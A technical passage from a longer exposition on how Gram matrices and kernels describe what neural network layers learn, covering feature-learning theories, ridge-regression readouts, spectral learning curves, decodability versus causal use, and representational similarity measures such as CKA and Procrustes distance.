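Φ alone therefore does not determine how the outputs change. In the two-layer linear network, the tangent kernel is Θᵢⱼ = hᵢ·hⱼ + |a|²xᵢ·xⱼ. Suppose two networks have the same Φ, but |a|² is 0.1 in the first and 2 in the second. If two photographs have perpendicular feature vectors and their raw images have an inner product of 0.5, then Θᵢⱼ is 0.05 in the first network and 1 in the second. The same error on one photograph therefore changes the output for the other 20 times as fast in the second network. Φ also omits the errors, which depend on the readout and the targets.

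At infinite width, the kernels evolve in the same way during training for every random initialisation. The units of a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, which depends on the kernels, and the kernels are themselves averages over that distribution. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve for both numerically. They guess the kernels, simulate a sample of units, recompute the averages and repeat until the kernels stop changing. The approach is called dynamical mean-field theory because each unit responds to the average of all the others. The calculation needs the inner products between activations at different training times as well as at the same time. It also needs two more kernels for the interaction between forward and backward signals, which pass through the same weights.

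The theory was tested on a tanh network with three hidden layers, trained on ten images from CIFAR-10. At a width of 2,500, the predicted feature kernels Φ and gradient kernels G matched those of the trained network. The cosine similarity between predicted and measured kernels was close to 1 even at a width of about 500. Random errors in Φ accumulate on the forward pass, so they were largest in the later layers, while those in G were largest in the early layers.

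Simpler theories became inaccurate when features changed substantially. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested several, including one that kept the tangent kernel fixed and one that added only the leading correction, on a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. All matched the network at small γ₀, but only the full theory remained accurate as γ₀ increased. In a more realistic test, they trained convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. Networks with equal γ₀ had similar error curves and changes in the last layer's Gram matrix, despite different widths.

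The theory's close match on ten images may not hold on a large dataset. The theory assumes that the number of images and the training time stay fixed while the width grows, and its derivation uses methods from physics that are not fully rigorous. It also takes a lot of computation, because its kernels are PT × PT matrices for P images and T time points. With 50,000 images and 100 time points, each matrix would have 5 million rows.

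### A posterior over Gram matrices

Bayesian theories describe which features are probable given the data, without modeling the course of training. They update a prior, the distribution of the features before any targets are known, to a posterior. Yang and colleagues show that in deep Gaussian processes the posterior, like the prior, can be written in terms of Gram matrices alone, because the outputs depend on the last layer only through its Gram matrix. The posterior gives any rotated copy of a layer's features the same probability as the original, so it is unaffected by the choice of axes, which the Gram matrix does not record.

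This form also explains why the standard infinite-width limit has no feature learning. The logarithm of the prior grows in proportion to the width, but the term for the targets does not, so in a wide enough model the prior overwhelms the data. Yang and colleagues restore the balance by increasing the weight of the targets along with the width, as if the model had to predict many copies of the same labels. The most probable Gram matrices then maximise

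log P(Y | Φᴸ) − ν₁D₁ − ν₂D₂ − … − νᴸDᴸ.

The first term is larger when the last layer predicts the targets better. Dₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares a Gaussian whose covariance is the layer's Gram matrix with one whose covariance comes from applying the untrained recursion to the layer below. The constants ν are the layers' relative widths. Each layer therefore departs from the untrained recursion only as far as the improvement in predictions outweighs the added divergence. On the yacht data, the matrices that maximised this expression closely matched those of the fitted model.

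Features can also change abruptly as the training set grows. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, studied two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, a procedure that samples from a Bayesian posterior. On a parity task, the networks' outputs had no correlation with the target until the training set reached a critical size, when it rose sharply. With 100 examples, hardly any units were aligned with the target. With 1,000, a few were strongly aligned and most remained unspecialised. Their simplest theory, which treats every unit as a draw from the same distribution, roughly predicted the transition point but greatly underestimated how much the networks improved afterwards. The theory matched the networks' errors once it also allowed the weights from relevant inputs to grow more than the others.

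### Stretching the input space

A kernel is defined for all inputs, so we can also use it to compute how far apart a layer places two inputs that differ only slightly. For inputs t and t + ε, the squared distance between the feature vectors is k(t + ε, t + ε) − 2k(t + ε, t) + k(t, t). When ε is small, this is approximately gε², where g is ∂²k(s, t)/∂s∂t evaluated at s = t. The layer therefore scales lengths near t by a factor of √g.

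For inputs s and t between −1 and 1, the toy layer with feature map (max(0, 1 − t), max(0, 1 + t)) has the kernel 2 + 2st, so g = 2 and the layer stretches lengths by a factor of about 1.41. Beyond 1, only one unit is active, so g = 1 and the layer preserves lengths. With several input coordinates, g becomes a matrix of second derivatives, one for each pair of coordinates, and √(det g) is the factor by which the layer magnifies small volumes. A Gram matrix on widely spaced probes does not determine these derivatives, so estimating them requires the feature map itself or probes that are very close together.

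Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measured how training changes the amount by which a network magnifies areas of input space. In an infinitely wide single-layer network with random Gaussian weights, the magnification depends only on an input's distance from the origin. Lazy training preserves this symmetry because the kernel does not change. In networks that learned features, however, training enlarged areas along the boundaries between classes, both in small networks on two-dimensional tasks and in deep residual networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Areas also expanded in a network trained without labels using Barlow Twins.

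Any accurate classifier has to change its output quickly near a decision boundary, but a hidden layer need not stretch the space there, because a readout with large weights could amplify small differences. The networks' accuracy therefore doesn't imply the stretching that was measured. Around 2000, Amari and Wu proposed enlarging the areas near decision boundaries in kernel classifiers, which improved accuracy on some small tasks. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave open when such stretching is necessary for good accuracy on new inputs.

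### Kernel movement and generalisation

A large change in the kernel does not imply better generalisation. The derivation of the yyᵀ component holds for any list of target numbers, including random labels. If someone assigned "dog" and "lorry" to photographs by coin toss, gradient descent would still make the features of training photographs with the same label more similar.

Göring and colleagues tested this in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* by training networks on true and shuffled labels. They measured the value of the learned features by subtracting the network's test error from that of kernel regression with the initial tangent kernel. On merged-staircase functions, which are sums of products that build on one another, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the networks' test error was orders of magnitude lower with more than about 1,000 training examples.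 On CIFAR-10, kernel regression did about as well as the network up to about 10,000 examples.

They then checked whether measures of kernel movement could distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. One measure, 1 minus the CKA between the tangent kernels before and after training, did not separate the two for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. On the staircase functions, true labels produced more movement with about 3,000 examples or more. But this difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, which pushes training towards the lazy regime, and the test error hardly changed.

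Measures based on the last hidden layer's Gram matrix, K, also failed to distinguish training on true labels from training on shuffled ones. Göring and colleagues counted how many of K's leading eigenvectors they needed to account for 95% of the trained network's output. A low count is characteristic of neural collapse. The counts followed similar patterns for true and shuffled labels on both tasks. Another measure divides the square of an input's diagonal entry in K by the sum of squares in its row, which indicates how little the input's features overlap with those of other inputs. It did not separate true from shuffled labels on the staircase functions either, although with 20,000 examples the test loss was 0.0000002 for true labels and 6.4 for shuffled ones.

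The Gram matrix can still help in studying generalisation, but the choice of inputs matters. If training images group by label, the network may have memorised them. Grouping by true label among new images is better evidence of generalisation, since a network trained on random labels cannot learn which new images belong together. A network may also generalise well when its kernel changes little during training, if the initial kernel already suits the task.

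Bhandarkar and Hanin's analysis of a single gradient step gives an exact example of a kernel changing without improving predictions. They compared the kernels before and after the step by using each in ridge regression, a form of kernel regression that shrinks predictions to reduce the effect of noise. At the same ridge strength, the new kernel multiplied every prediction by a constant of at least 1. This can correct excessive shrinkage, but it also amplifies noise. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the new kernel never outperforms the original one with a well-chosen ridge strength. The new kernel can do better if the inputs vary much more along one direction and the target depends on that direction strongly enough relative to the noise.

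## What a linear readout can extract

Ridge regression, which Bhandarkar and Hanin used to compare kernels, provides the strongest link between a Gram matrix and the functions a layer can support. If a researcher freezes a layer and trains a new linear readout on its feature vectors, with a penalty on large weights, the readout's predictions depend on the features only through their inner products.

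### Ridge regression from inner products

Let the rows of X be the feature vectors of n training inputs, and let y be the list of their targets. A linear readout with weights w predicts φ(x)·w for input x. Ridge regression chooses the w that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + μ‖w‖²,

where the ridge strength μ is a positive number that sets the price of large weights. Harvey and colleagues interpret this price, for a brain, as the cost of building and maintaining strong synapses. Small weights also limit noise. If each unit's activation has independent noise of variance σ², the prediction has noise of variance σ²‖w‖².

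Any w is the sum of a part in the span of the training feature vectors and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part makes w longer without changing any training prediction, so the best w has none. It must therefore have the form w = Xᵀa, with one coefficient in a per training input. The training predictions are then XXᵀa = Ka, the squared length of w is aᵀKa, and the quantity to minimise becomes

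‖y − Ka‖² + μaᵀKa.

Setting the derivative to zero gives K[(K + μI)a − y] = 0, which a = (K + μI)⁻¹y solves. The inverse exists because K has no negative eigenvalues and μ is positive. For a new input x, the prediction is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + μI)⁻¹y,

where k(x) lists the inner products of x's feature vector with those of the training inputs. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, start from the same formula. It contains no feature vectors and no unit axes.

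Two layers with the same kernel therefore give the same predictions for any training set, targets and μ, even if their widths differ. The first step of the derivation did not depend on squared error, so the conclusion also holds for logistic regression with the same penalty.

### Any labelling may be decodable

If K is invertible, setting μ to zero and a = K⁻¹y gives training predictions KK⁻¹y = y for any y. K is invertible when the feature vectors are linearly independent, as they usually are if the layer has more units than there are inputs. With 1,000 photographs and 4,096 units, a linear readout can usually separate the dogs from the lorries perfectly, but it can usually fit labels assigned by coin toss perfectly too. Perfect decoding on the probe set may therefore reflect only the width of the layer.

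If the Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue, a linear readout cannot produce some labellings of the inputs. In the toy layer with feature vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), a linear readout's output for the middle input is always the average of the other two outputs, so it cannot produce 1, −1 and 1.

Testing the readout on new inputs is more informative, but a high score can still mislead. In text, the same words recur, so a readout that has memorised one label per word can do well on new sentences. A common precaution is to train a second readout on a control task, in which each word has a random label, and subtract its score from the first readout's. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference, called selectivity, to measure how decodable a property is.

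### The cost of a labelling

Labellings that a readout can fit perfectly may still require very different weights. The shortest w that fits y exactly is Xᵀa with a = K⁻¹y, and its squared length is

‖w‖² = aᵀKa = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Suppose two inputs have feature vectors of length 1 and an inner product of 0.9, so that K has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The labels (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both eigenvectors of K:

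| Labels | Eigenvalue of K | Cost yᵀK⁻¹y | Share fitted when μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.9 | 1.05 | 95% |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | 20 | 50% |

We can check the larger squared weight length, 20, geometrically. The squared distance between the two vectors is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, so they are about 0.45 apart. To change its output by 2 over that distance, a readout needs a weight vector of length at least 2/√0.2 = √20, or about 4.5. If every unit had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the output noise would be about 0.45 for the labels (1, −1) and 0.10 for (1, 1).

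For larger matrices, let u₁, u₂, … be perpendicular unit eigenvectors of K with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. Then

yᵀK⁻¹y = (u₁·y)²/λ₁ + (u₂·y)²/λ₂ + …

A linear readout can fit a labelling with small weights if the labelling consists mostly of eigenvectors of the Gram matrix with large eigenvalues. Ridge regression with penalty μ fits a share λ/(λ + μ) of the labelling's component along each eigenvector, where λ is the eigenvalue, so it reproduces the components with large eigenvalues almost fully and shrinks those with small ones. The size of the weights also depends on the overall scale of the features, because doubling every activation divides the squared norm of the required weights by four. To compare layers, we should first rescale their Gram matrices, for example to an average diagonal entry of 1.

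*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) bounds the error of wide ReLU networks on new inputs using a quantity of this kind, with K replaced by a kernel built from gradients at initialisation. On MNIST and CIFAR, this quantity differed markedly between true and random labels.

That kernel was fixed before training. A trained layer's K has already adapted to its training labels, so a linear readout can fit them with smaller weights. In the earlier example of four photographs with labels ±1, the smallest squared weight norm that fits the training labels, yᵀK⁻¹y, is 4 before training. After training with γ₀ = 20 it is 0.1, or about 1.1 after rescaling, close to the minimum of 1. Training on random labels would reduce the norm for those labels just as much, which fits the results of Göring and colleagues on shuffled labels.

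### Spectral alignment and learning curves

The eigenvalues also determine how many examples a readout needs. A kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns over all possible inputs. On a large sample of n inputs, their values approximate the eigenvectors of K, and each eigenfunction's eigenvalue η is approximately the corresponding eigenvalue of K divided by n. Any target the features can express linearly is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions with non-zero eigenvalues.

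Bordelon and colleagues derived an approximate learning curve for each eigenfunction. In the notation of a follow-up by the same three researchers, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, a readout trained on P random examples recovers on average the share

Pη/(Pη + κ)

of an eigenfunction's contribution to the target. This is the ridge formula λ/(λ + μ) with Pη in place of λ and an effective ridge κ in place of μ. The effective ridge solves

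κ = μ + (sum over all eigenfunctions of κη/(κ + Pη)).

If Pη is much smaller than κ, an eigenfunction adds about η to the sum. Eigenfunctions that are still too weak to learn therefore act like an extra penalty, even when μ is zero.

If κ = 0.5 and P = 100, the readout recovers 95% of a pattern with η = 0.1 but only 17% of one with η = 0.001. Recovering 95% of the weaker pattern would take about 9,500 examples at the same κ, or somewhat fewer in practice because κ falls as P grows. Without label noise, the squared error remaining in each pattern is its initial value times (κ/(κ + Pη))², times a factor common to all patterns.

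A target is spectrally aligned with a kernel if most of it lies along the leading eigenfunctions. Canatar and colleagues measure this by the cumulative power, the fraction of the target's squared size in the first few eigenfunctions. They used kernel regression to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and, separately, eights from nines. The error fell faster for zeros and ones. The eigenvalues of K were very similar for the two tasks, so they could not have been used to predict which was easier, but the cumulative power rose faster for zeros and ones.

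For some inputs, the theory predicts distinct stages of learning. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and the kernel depends only on their inner products, the eigenfunctions are polynomials sorted by degree, and learning those of degree k takes on the order of dᵏ examples. Bordelon and colleagues found that trained networks also learned lower degrees first. A four-layer network with 500 units per layer began to learn degree-2 targets only after about 200 examples and did not learn degree-4 targets at all in the range they tested. The predicted learning curve also matched that of a network trained on subsets of 8,000 MNIST digits.

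Canatar and colleagues found that when labels are noisy, adding training data can make the error rise before it falls again, because the readout begins to fit the noise. Parts of the target that lie along eigenfunctions with zero eigenvalues also act like noise, since no linear readout can learn them.

The formula comes from approximations used in statistical physics, and it assumes a kernel that doesn't depend on the training examples. This assumption is reasonable for very wide networks in the lazy regime. For a layer that has learned features, the formula applies only if the new readout is trained on different examples from those used to train the layer.

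### Layer by layer in trained networks

In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Canatar and Pehlevan applied these ideas to each layer of trained image classifiers. They trained 48 versions of a residual network on CIFAR-10 with squared error, varying the optimiser, batch size, shortcut connections and data augmentation. They kept the 36 whose training accuracy exceeded 95%. Test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%.

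Fitting a linear readout to a layer by least squares is kernel regression with that layer's kernel, so they treated each of ten layers as a separate kernel. They did not compare the layers by regression error, however, but by the CKA between each layer's Gram matrix and that of the targets. This alignment rose steadily with depth, on both training and test images, while alignment with the raw images fell. Across the 36 networks, it correlated with test accuracy as follows:

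| Alignment with the targets | Correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last layer, training images | 0.53 |
| Last layer, test images | 0.85 |
| Average over layers, training images | 0.83 |
| Average over layers, test images | 0.92 |

In the most accurate network, training reduced the ranks of the last two layers' Gram matrices from 512 and 256 to about 10, the number of classes. In the least accurate network, the ranks stayed high. A third network had an alignment of nearly 1 in its last two layers on the training images but a test accuracy of only 75.2%.

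Some of these correlations reflect the training settings. Using momentum in the optimiser correlated at 0.94 with last-layer alignment on training images but at only 0.45 with test accuracy. Data augmentation correlated weakly with alignment (0.16) and strongly with test accuracy (0.81). Canatar and Pehlevan also note that a network's output is not the kernel regression solution for its last layer, so a well-aligned kernel does not guarantee an accurate network.

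### Decoders outside the result

A linear readout can miss a property that is easy to decode in another way. Suppose four inputs have the feature vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the label is 1 if the two entries have the same sign and −1 otherwise. This labelling is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue zero, so a linear readout recovers none of it, but multiplying the two entries gives every label exactly. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, therefore measure information relative to a chosen family of decoders. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a decoder based on the Gaussian kernel that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear decoders in several languages.

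The formula yᵀK⁻¹y gives the smallest squared weight norm with which a linear readout can fit the targets y. It does not apply to nonlinear decoders, but K may still determine their predictions. A Gaussian-kernel decoder uses only the distances between feature vectors, which we can compute from K. A decoder that treats some units differently from others, such as a decision tree that splits on one activation at a time, needs the individual activations, which K does not determine.

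The choice of penalty matters for the same reason. Rotations don't change the ridge (L2) penalty, which is the squared length of w. They can change an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute weights and favours readouts that use few units. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) notes that orthogonal transformations never affect learning with an L2 penalty, but that with an L1 penalty only special cases, such as reordering the units, leave learning unaffected.

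For example, suppose one unit out of 4,096 gives the label directly. A readout with a weight of 1 on that unit has an L1 penalty of 1. After a random rotation, the equivalent readout needs small weights on nearly all the units, and its L1 penalty is about 51, although its squared length is still 1. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves that a learning algorithm unaffected by rotations has the same expected loss on every rotated version of a problem, if the inputs have no preferred direction. Such an algorithm cannot benefit from the label's dependence on a single unit. A readout trained with an L1 penalty may therefore need far fewer examples on the original layer than on the rotated one, even though both have the same K.

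### Decodable and used

A readout that a researcher trains may differ from the network's own readout, which the Gram matrix K does not contain. Harvey and colleagues show that several similarity scores are averages over decoding tasks, but they accept that decodability may be an imperfect proxy for function. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers usually have to change the activations and observe the output.

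Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the language model Gemma 2 9B uses a direction that separates true from false statements almost perfectly. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, then removed the direction at one layer. This changed 18.1% of its answers, while removing random features changed under 1%. The model therefore used the direction, but most answers did not depend on it at that layer.

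They also used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the decoder's weights changed about 6% of answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both this alignment and how sensitive the output was to them changed 12%. So a large weight in a trained readout is weak evidence that the model relies on the corresponding feature.

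A linear readout can also recover information that later layers no longer use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes such information as left over from earlier processing. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example in a transformer trained to count black shapes. This network has a feature vector for each patch of the image and one more, the CLS token, from which it computes the answer. In the final layers, linear readouts recovered the count with over 90% accuracy from patches containing objects, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, readouts from the same patches were inaccurate, yet replacing the activation of a single patch could change the answer from 1 to 2. Poor decoding therefore doesn't show that a representation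 is unimportant. The experiment used one network and 20 pairs of very simple images.

Larger vision-language models show a similar gap. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering an image hardly affected one model's answer. In the vision components of six models, L2-regularised linear readouts, the kind that K determines, distinguished altered from original images with 72–79% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so the information was present, but the readouts could not recover it reliably.

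Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used nonlinear decoders on edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. In about half of the cases where a 3-billion-parameter model gave the usual count instead of the correct one, the decoders assigned the correct count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer. Copying the last token's activations from the run on the edited picture into the run on the original had little effect until late layers. But the model could still get information about the original picture from its other tokens, so this test does not show that the middle layers made no use of the visual information.

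Models also differ in how much they use linearly decodable information. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between words and their broader categories were linearly decodable in all four models it tested. However, changing the activations along the decoded directions affected word predictions much less in Qwen3 14B than in two Llama models.

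Sometimes the network's own readout extracts the information, but the network loses it when choosing an answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. An L2-regularised linear readout, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" did so 89% of the time, but the "YES" score was always higher. Shifting the threshold by a constant raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did adding four worked examples to the prompt.

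A shifted threshold cannot explain every gap between a model's outputs and what a readout finds in its activations. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well language models' output probabilities and internal activations ranked correct answers to factual questions above incorrect ones. The activations gave better rankings, with an average relative gap of 40%, and this gap can't come from a shifted threshold because moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking.

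The relation between decodability and use can also change during training. Wang and colleagues followed 12 linguistic properties through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia language models. At each checkpoint they measured how much of the training loss's gradient lay along the directions a linear readout used for a property, compared with the directions used for that property's control task. Decodability usually kept rising, but for properties such as part of speech the gradient measure peaked within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined. K contains no gradients, so this decline could not have been detected from it. The size of the gradient does not prove whether a model uses a property. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the 16 features with the largest gradients changed only about 5% of answers.

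## Comparing two networks through their Gram matrices

Two layers with the same kernel give identical ridge-regression predictions. But separately trained networks almost never have identical kernels, so researchers need to measure how far apart their Gram matrices are. If X and Y hold two layers' feature vectors for the same n inputs in the same order, we can compare K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ entry by entry, even if the layers have different widths.

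The running example uses four pictures: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Layer A has two units. The first outputs 4 for red and 0 for blue, and the second outputs 2 for squares and 0 for circles. Layer B has one unit, which outputs 2 for red and 0 for blue. Both layers represent colour, but only A represents shape.

### Four measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two layers' lists of pairwise distances, each with n(n − 1)/2 entries. In layer A, pictures that differ only in shape are 2 apart, pictures that differ only in colour are 4 apart, and pictures that differ in both are about 4.5 apart. In layer B, these distances are 0, 2 and 2. Spearman's rank correlation between the lists is 0.87, which is below 1 because B places the last two kinds of pair equally far apart. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues treat RSA as a framework,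 because the analyst chooses both the dissimilarity and the way of comparing the lists, and these choices determine which changes to the features affect the score.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products. We first subtract each layer's mean feature vector, which gives centred features X̃ and Ỹ with Gram matrices K̃ and L̃. For layer A, K̃ is:

| | red square | red circle | blue square | blue circle |
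|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| red circle | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| blue square | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| blue circle | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

For layer B, L̃ has 1 for every pair of the same colour and −1 for every other pair. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = (sum of all K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ) / √(sum of all K̃ᵢⱼ² × sum of all L̃ᵢⱼ²).

Each row contributes 5 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 16 to the numerator, for a total of 64. The squared entries sum to 272 for K̃ and 16 for L̃, so CKA is 64/√(272 × 16), or about 0.97. The numerator is also the sum of the squared entries of X̃ᵀỸ, which has one row per unit of A and one column per unit of B. Its entries here are 8 and 0, which gives 8² + 0² = 64. Computing the numerator this way saves a lot of computation when there are many more inputs than units.

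The centred kernel distance, ‖K̃ − L̃‖, omits the normalisation. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, which is about 12.6 in the example. If we double B's activations, every entry of L̃ changes from ±1 to ±4 and the distance falls to 4, but CKA stays at 0.97.

The Procrustes distance compares the feature vectors themselves. After padding Ỹ with a column of zeros and finding the best orthogonal transformation Q, as described earlier, we measure the difference that remains:

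‖X̃ − ỸQ‖² = ‖X̃‖² + ‖Ỹ‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of X̃ᵀỸ).

In the example this is 20 + 4 − 16 = 8, so the distance is about 2.8. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divide most comparison methods into those that fit a mapping between units and those that compare stimulus-by-stimulus matrices. Procrustes distance belongs to both groups, because it equals the Bures distance between the Gram matrices, a quantity from quantum information theory:

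tr K̃ + tr L̃ − 2 tr((K̃^½ L̃ K̃^½)^½) = ‖X̃ − ỸQ‖²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. We can therefore calculate it without the feature vectors.

The measures respond as follows when one layer's features change. RSA here uses Euclidean distances and rank correlation, and Procrustes distance uses centred features.

| Change to the features | RSA | CKA | Kernel distance | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
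| Rotating or reflecting them | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Adding one vector to all of them | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Doubling every activation | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Doubling one unit's activations | Can change | Can change | Changes | Changes |

RSA based on correlations between activation patterns can change even under rotation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that CKA can also change if some units are duplicated, because this increases the weight of whatever those units represent.

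For clustering many networks, a measure should also satisfy the triangle inequality, so that two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other. Williams and colleagues point out that CKA and RSA don't guarantee this. Suppose one layer represents only colour, another only shape, and a third both equally strongly. The third layer has a CKA of 0.71 with each of the others, so if we define distance as 1 − CKA, it is 0.29 from both. But the first two have a CKA of 0, so they are 1 apart, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29. Using the arccosine of CKA as the distance fixes this. In the example, the distances become 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy the inequality.

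### When RSA and CKA coincide

Centring a table D of squared distances gives JDJ = −2K̃, as shown earlier. If RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centres both tables and compares them by their cosine, the factors of −2 cancel and the result is exactly linear CKA. Williams derives this equivalence and concludes that centring is the only substantive difference between common versions of the two methods.

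Centring matters most when two layers have little in common. Suppose one layer places three inputs at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The centred Gram matrices are perpendicular, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first layer and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. The uncentred score is the cosine between these two lists, which is 18/54, or 1/3. Williams notes that this is the lowest score possible for three points in a plane. Squared distances are never negative, so the score stays positive even when the layers are unrelated, and a score of 0.4 could mean almost no similarity. Williams leaves open whether centring is always desirable.

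The equivalence extends to CKA with a Gaussian kernel k. The matching dissimilarity is 2 − 2k, which rises with distance and then levels off at 2. Gaussian CKA therefore gives the same result as centred RSA using a dissimilarity that is nearly the same for all far-apart pairs.

### An average over decoding tasks

So far these scores describe geometry. Harvey and colleagues show that several of them also describe how similarly two layers would perform if we trained a linear readout on each. Let z be a list of targets, one per input. For the first layer, they choose the readout weights w that maximise

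(1/n)zᵀX̃w − ½wᵀMw,

where M is a matrix that sets the penalty on the weights. The first term is large if the outputs line up with the targets. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = M⁻¹X̃ᵀz/n, so the readout's outputs are K̂z, where

K̂ = X̃M⁻¹X̃ᵀ/n

is the layer's normalised kernel. The same procedure gives outputs L̂z for the second layer.

For one list of targets, the squared difference between the outputs is zᵀ(K̂ − L̂)²z. This is a sum of products zᵢzⱼ, each multiplied by an entry of (K̂ − L̂)². Now draw the targets at random, with an average square of 1 and no correlation between inputs. The average of zᵢzⱼ is then 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal entries contribute. They add up to the sum of the squared entries of K̂ − L̂, which gives

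E‖K̂z − L̂z‖² = ‖K̂ − L̂‖².

The expected squared difference between the two optimal readouts is therefore the squared Frobenius distance (the entry-by-entry distance used above) between the normalised kernels. By the same argument, the expected inner product of the two readouts' outputs is the sum of the products of matching entries of K̂ and L̂.

Different penalties produce different measures. Write C = X̃ᵀX̃/n for the covariance matrix of a layer's units, I for the identity matrix and λ for a positive number:

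| Penalty matrix M | What is penalised | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of I | Large weights | Linear CKA, after normalisation |
| C | Large outputs | CCA, after normalisation |
| C + λI | Both | GULP distance |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For layers of equal width, the measure in the table is the average squared correlation. Penalising outputs instead of weights removes the advantage of high-variance directions, so CCA treats every labelling a layer can produce linearly as equally important. In the example, A can produce both the colour and shape labellings, but B can produce only the colour labelling. The cosine between their normalised kernels is 0.71 under this penalty, compared with 0.97 for CKA.

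GULP, short for unified linear probing, uses ordinary ridge regression with ridge strength λ. When λ is very large, C hardly affects the penalty, and the readouts become proportional to those that CKA compares. CKA therefore compares readouts penalized so heavily that they mostly follow a layer's largest directions of variation.

### The task that matters

CKA averages over all possible labellings, but a network is usually used for only a few. In the example, the two networks' best readouts for colour differ only in scale. For shape, A's best readout gives the right sign for every picture, while B's outputs zero for all of them. A CKA of 0.97 is therefore badly misleading if the task is to tell squares from circles.

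The problem can be worse in trained networks. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy property accounted for about ten times as much variance as the hard one, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both. Suppose a second network represented the easy property in the same way but did not represent the hard one at all. If the layers contained nothing else, the CKA between them would be 10/√101, or 0.995.

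Uncorrelated targets are also unlike most real tasks. A classifier should give two nearly identical photographs of one dog the same label, but random targets for them would be unrelated. Harvey and colleagues therefore replace the identity matrix with a kernel K_z, whose entries are the average products of the targets for each pair of inputs. The average inner product of the readouts' outputs then becomes tr(K̂K_zL̂). In the example, this is 0 if we include only shape labels. They also calculate the best and worst cases over all targets of fixed length, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K̂L̂ + L̂K̂). Reporting the worst case alongside the average would reveal some disagreements that a single score hides.

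Even with a well-chosen set of targets, the comparison covers only readouts that a researcher could train. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) observes that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance all have this limitation and that their inventors never meant them to prove that two systems share a mechanism.

### What a small Procrustes distance guarantees

A small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average, but similar readouts do not guarantee a small Procrustes distance. To state the bound, rescale both normalised kernels so that their diagonals sum to 1. Let p be the Procrustes distance between the corresponding features, which can range from 0 to √2, and let e = ‖K̂ − L̂‖ be the root-mean-square difference between the readouts. Harvey and colleagues prove that

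p⁴/r ≤ e² ≤ (4p² − p⁴)/r,

where r is the participation ratio of K̂ − L̂, computed from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. It measures how many dimensions the disagreement between the kernels is spread over, and it is at least 2.

If p is 0.1, e can be at most 0.14. The bound on p for a given e weakens as r grows. When e is 0.07, p is at most 0.32 if r = 2 but can reach 1 if r = 200.

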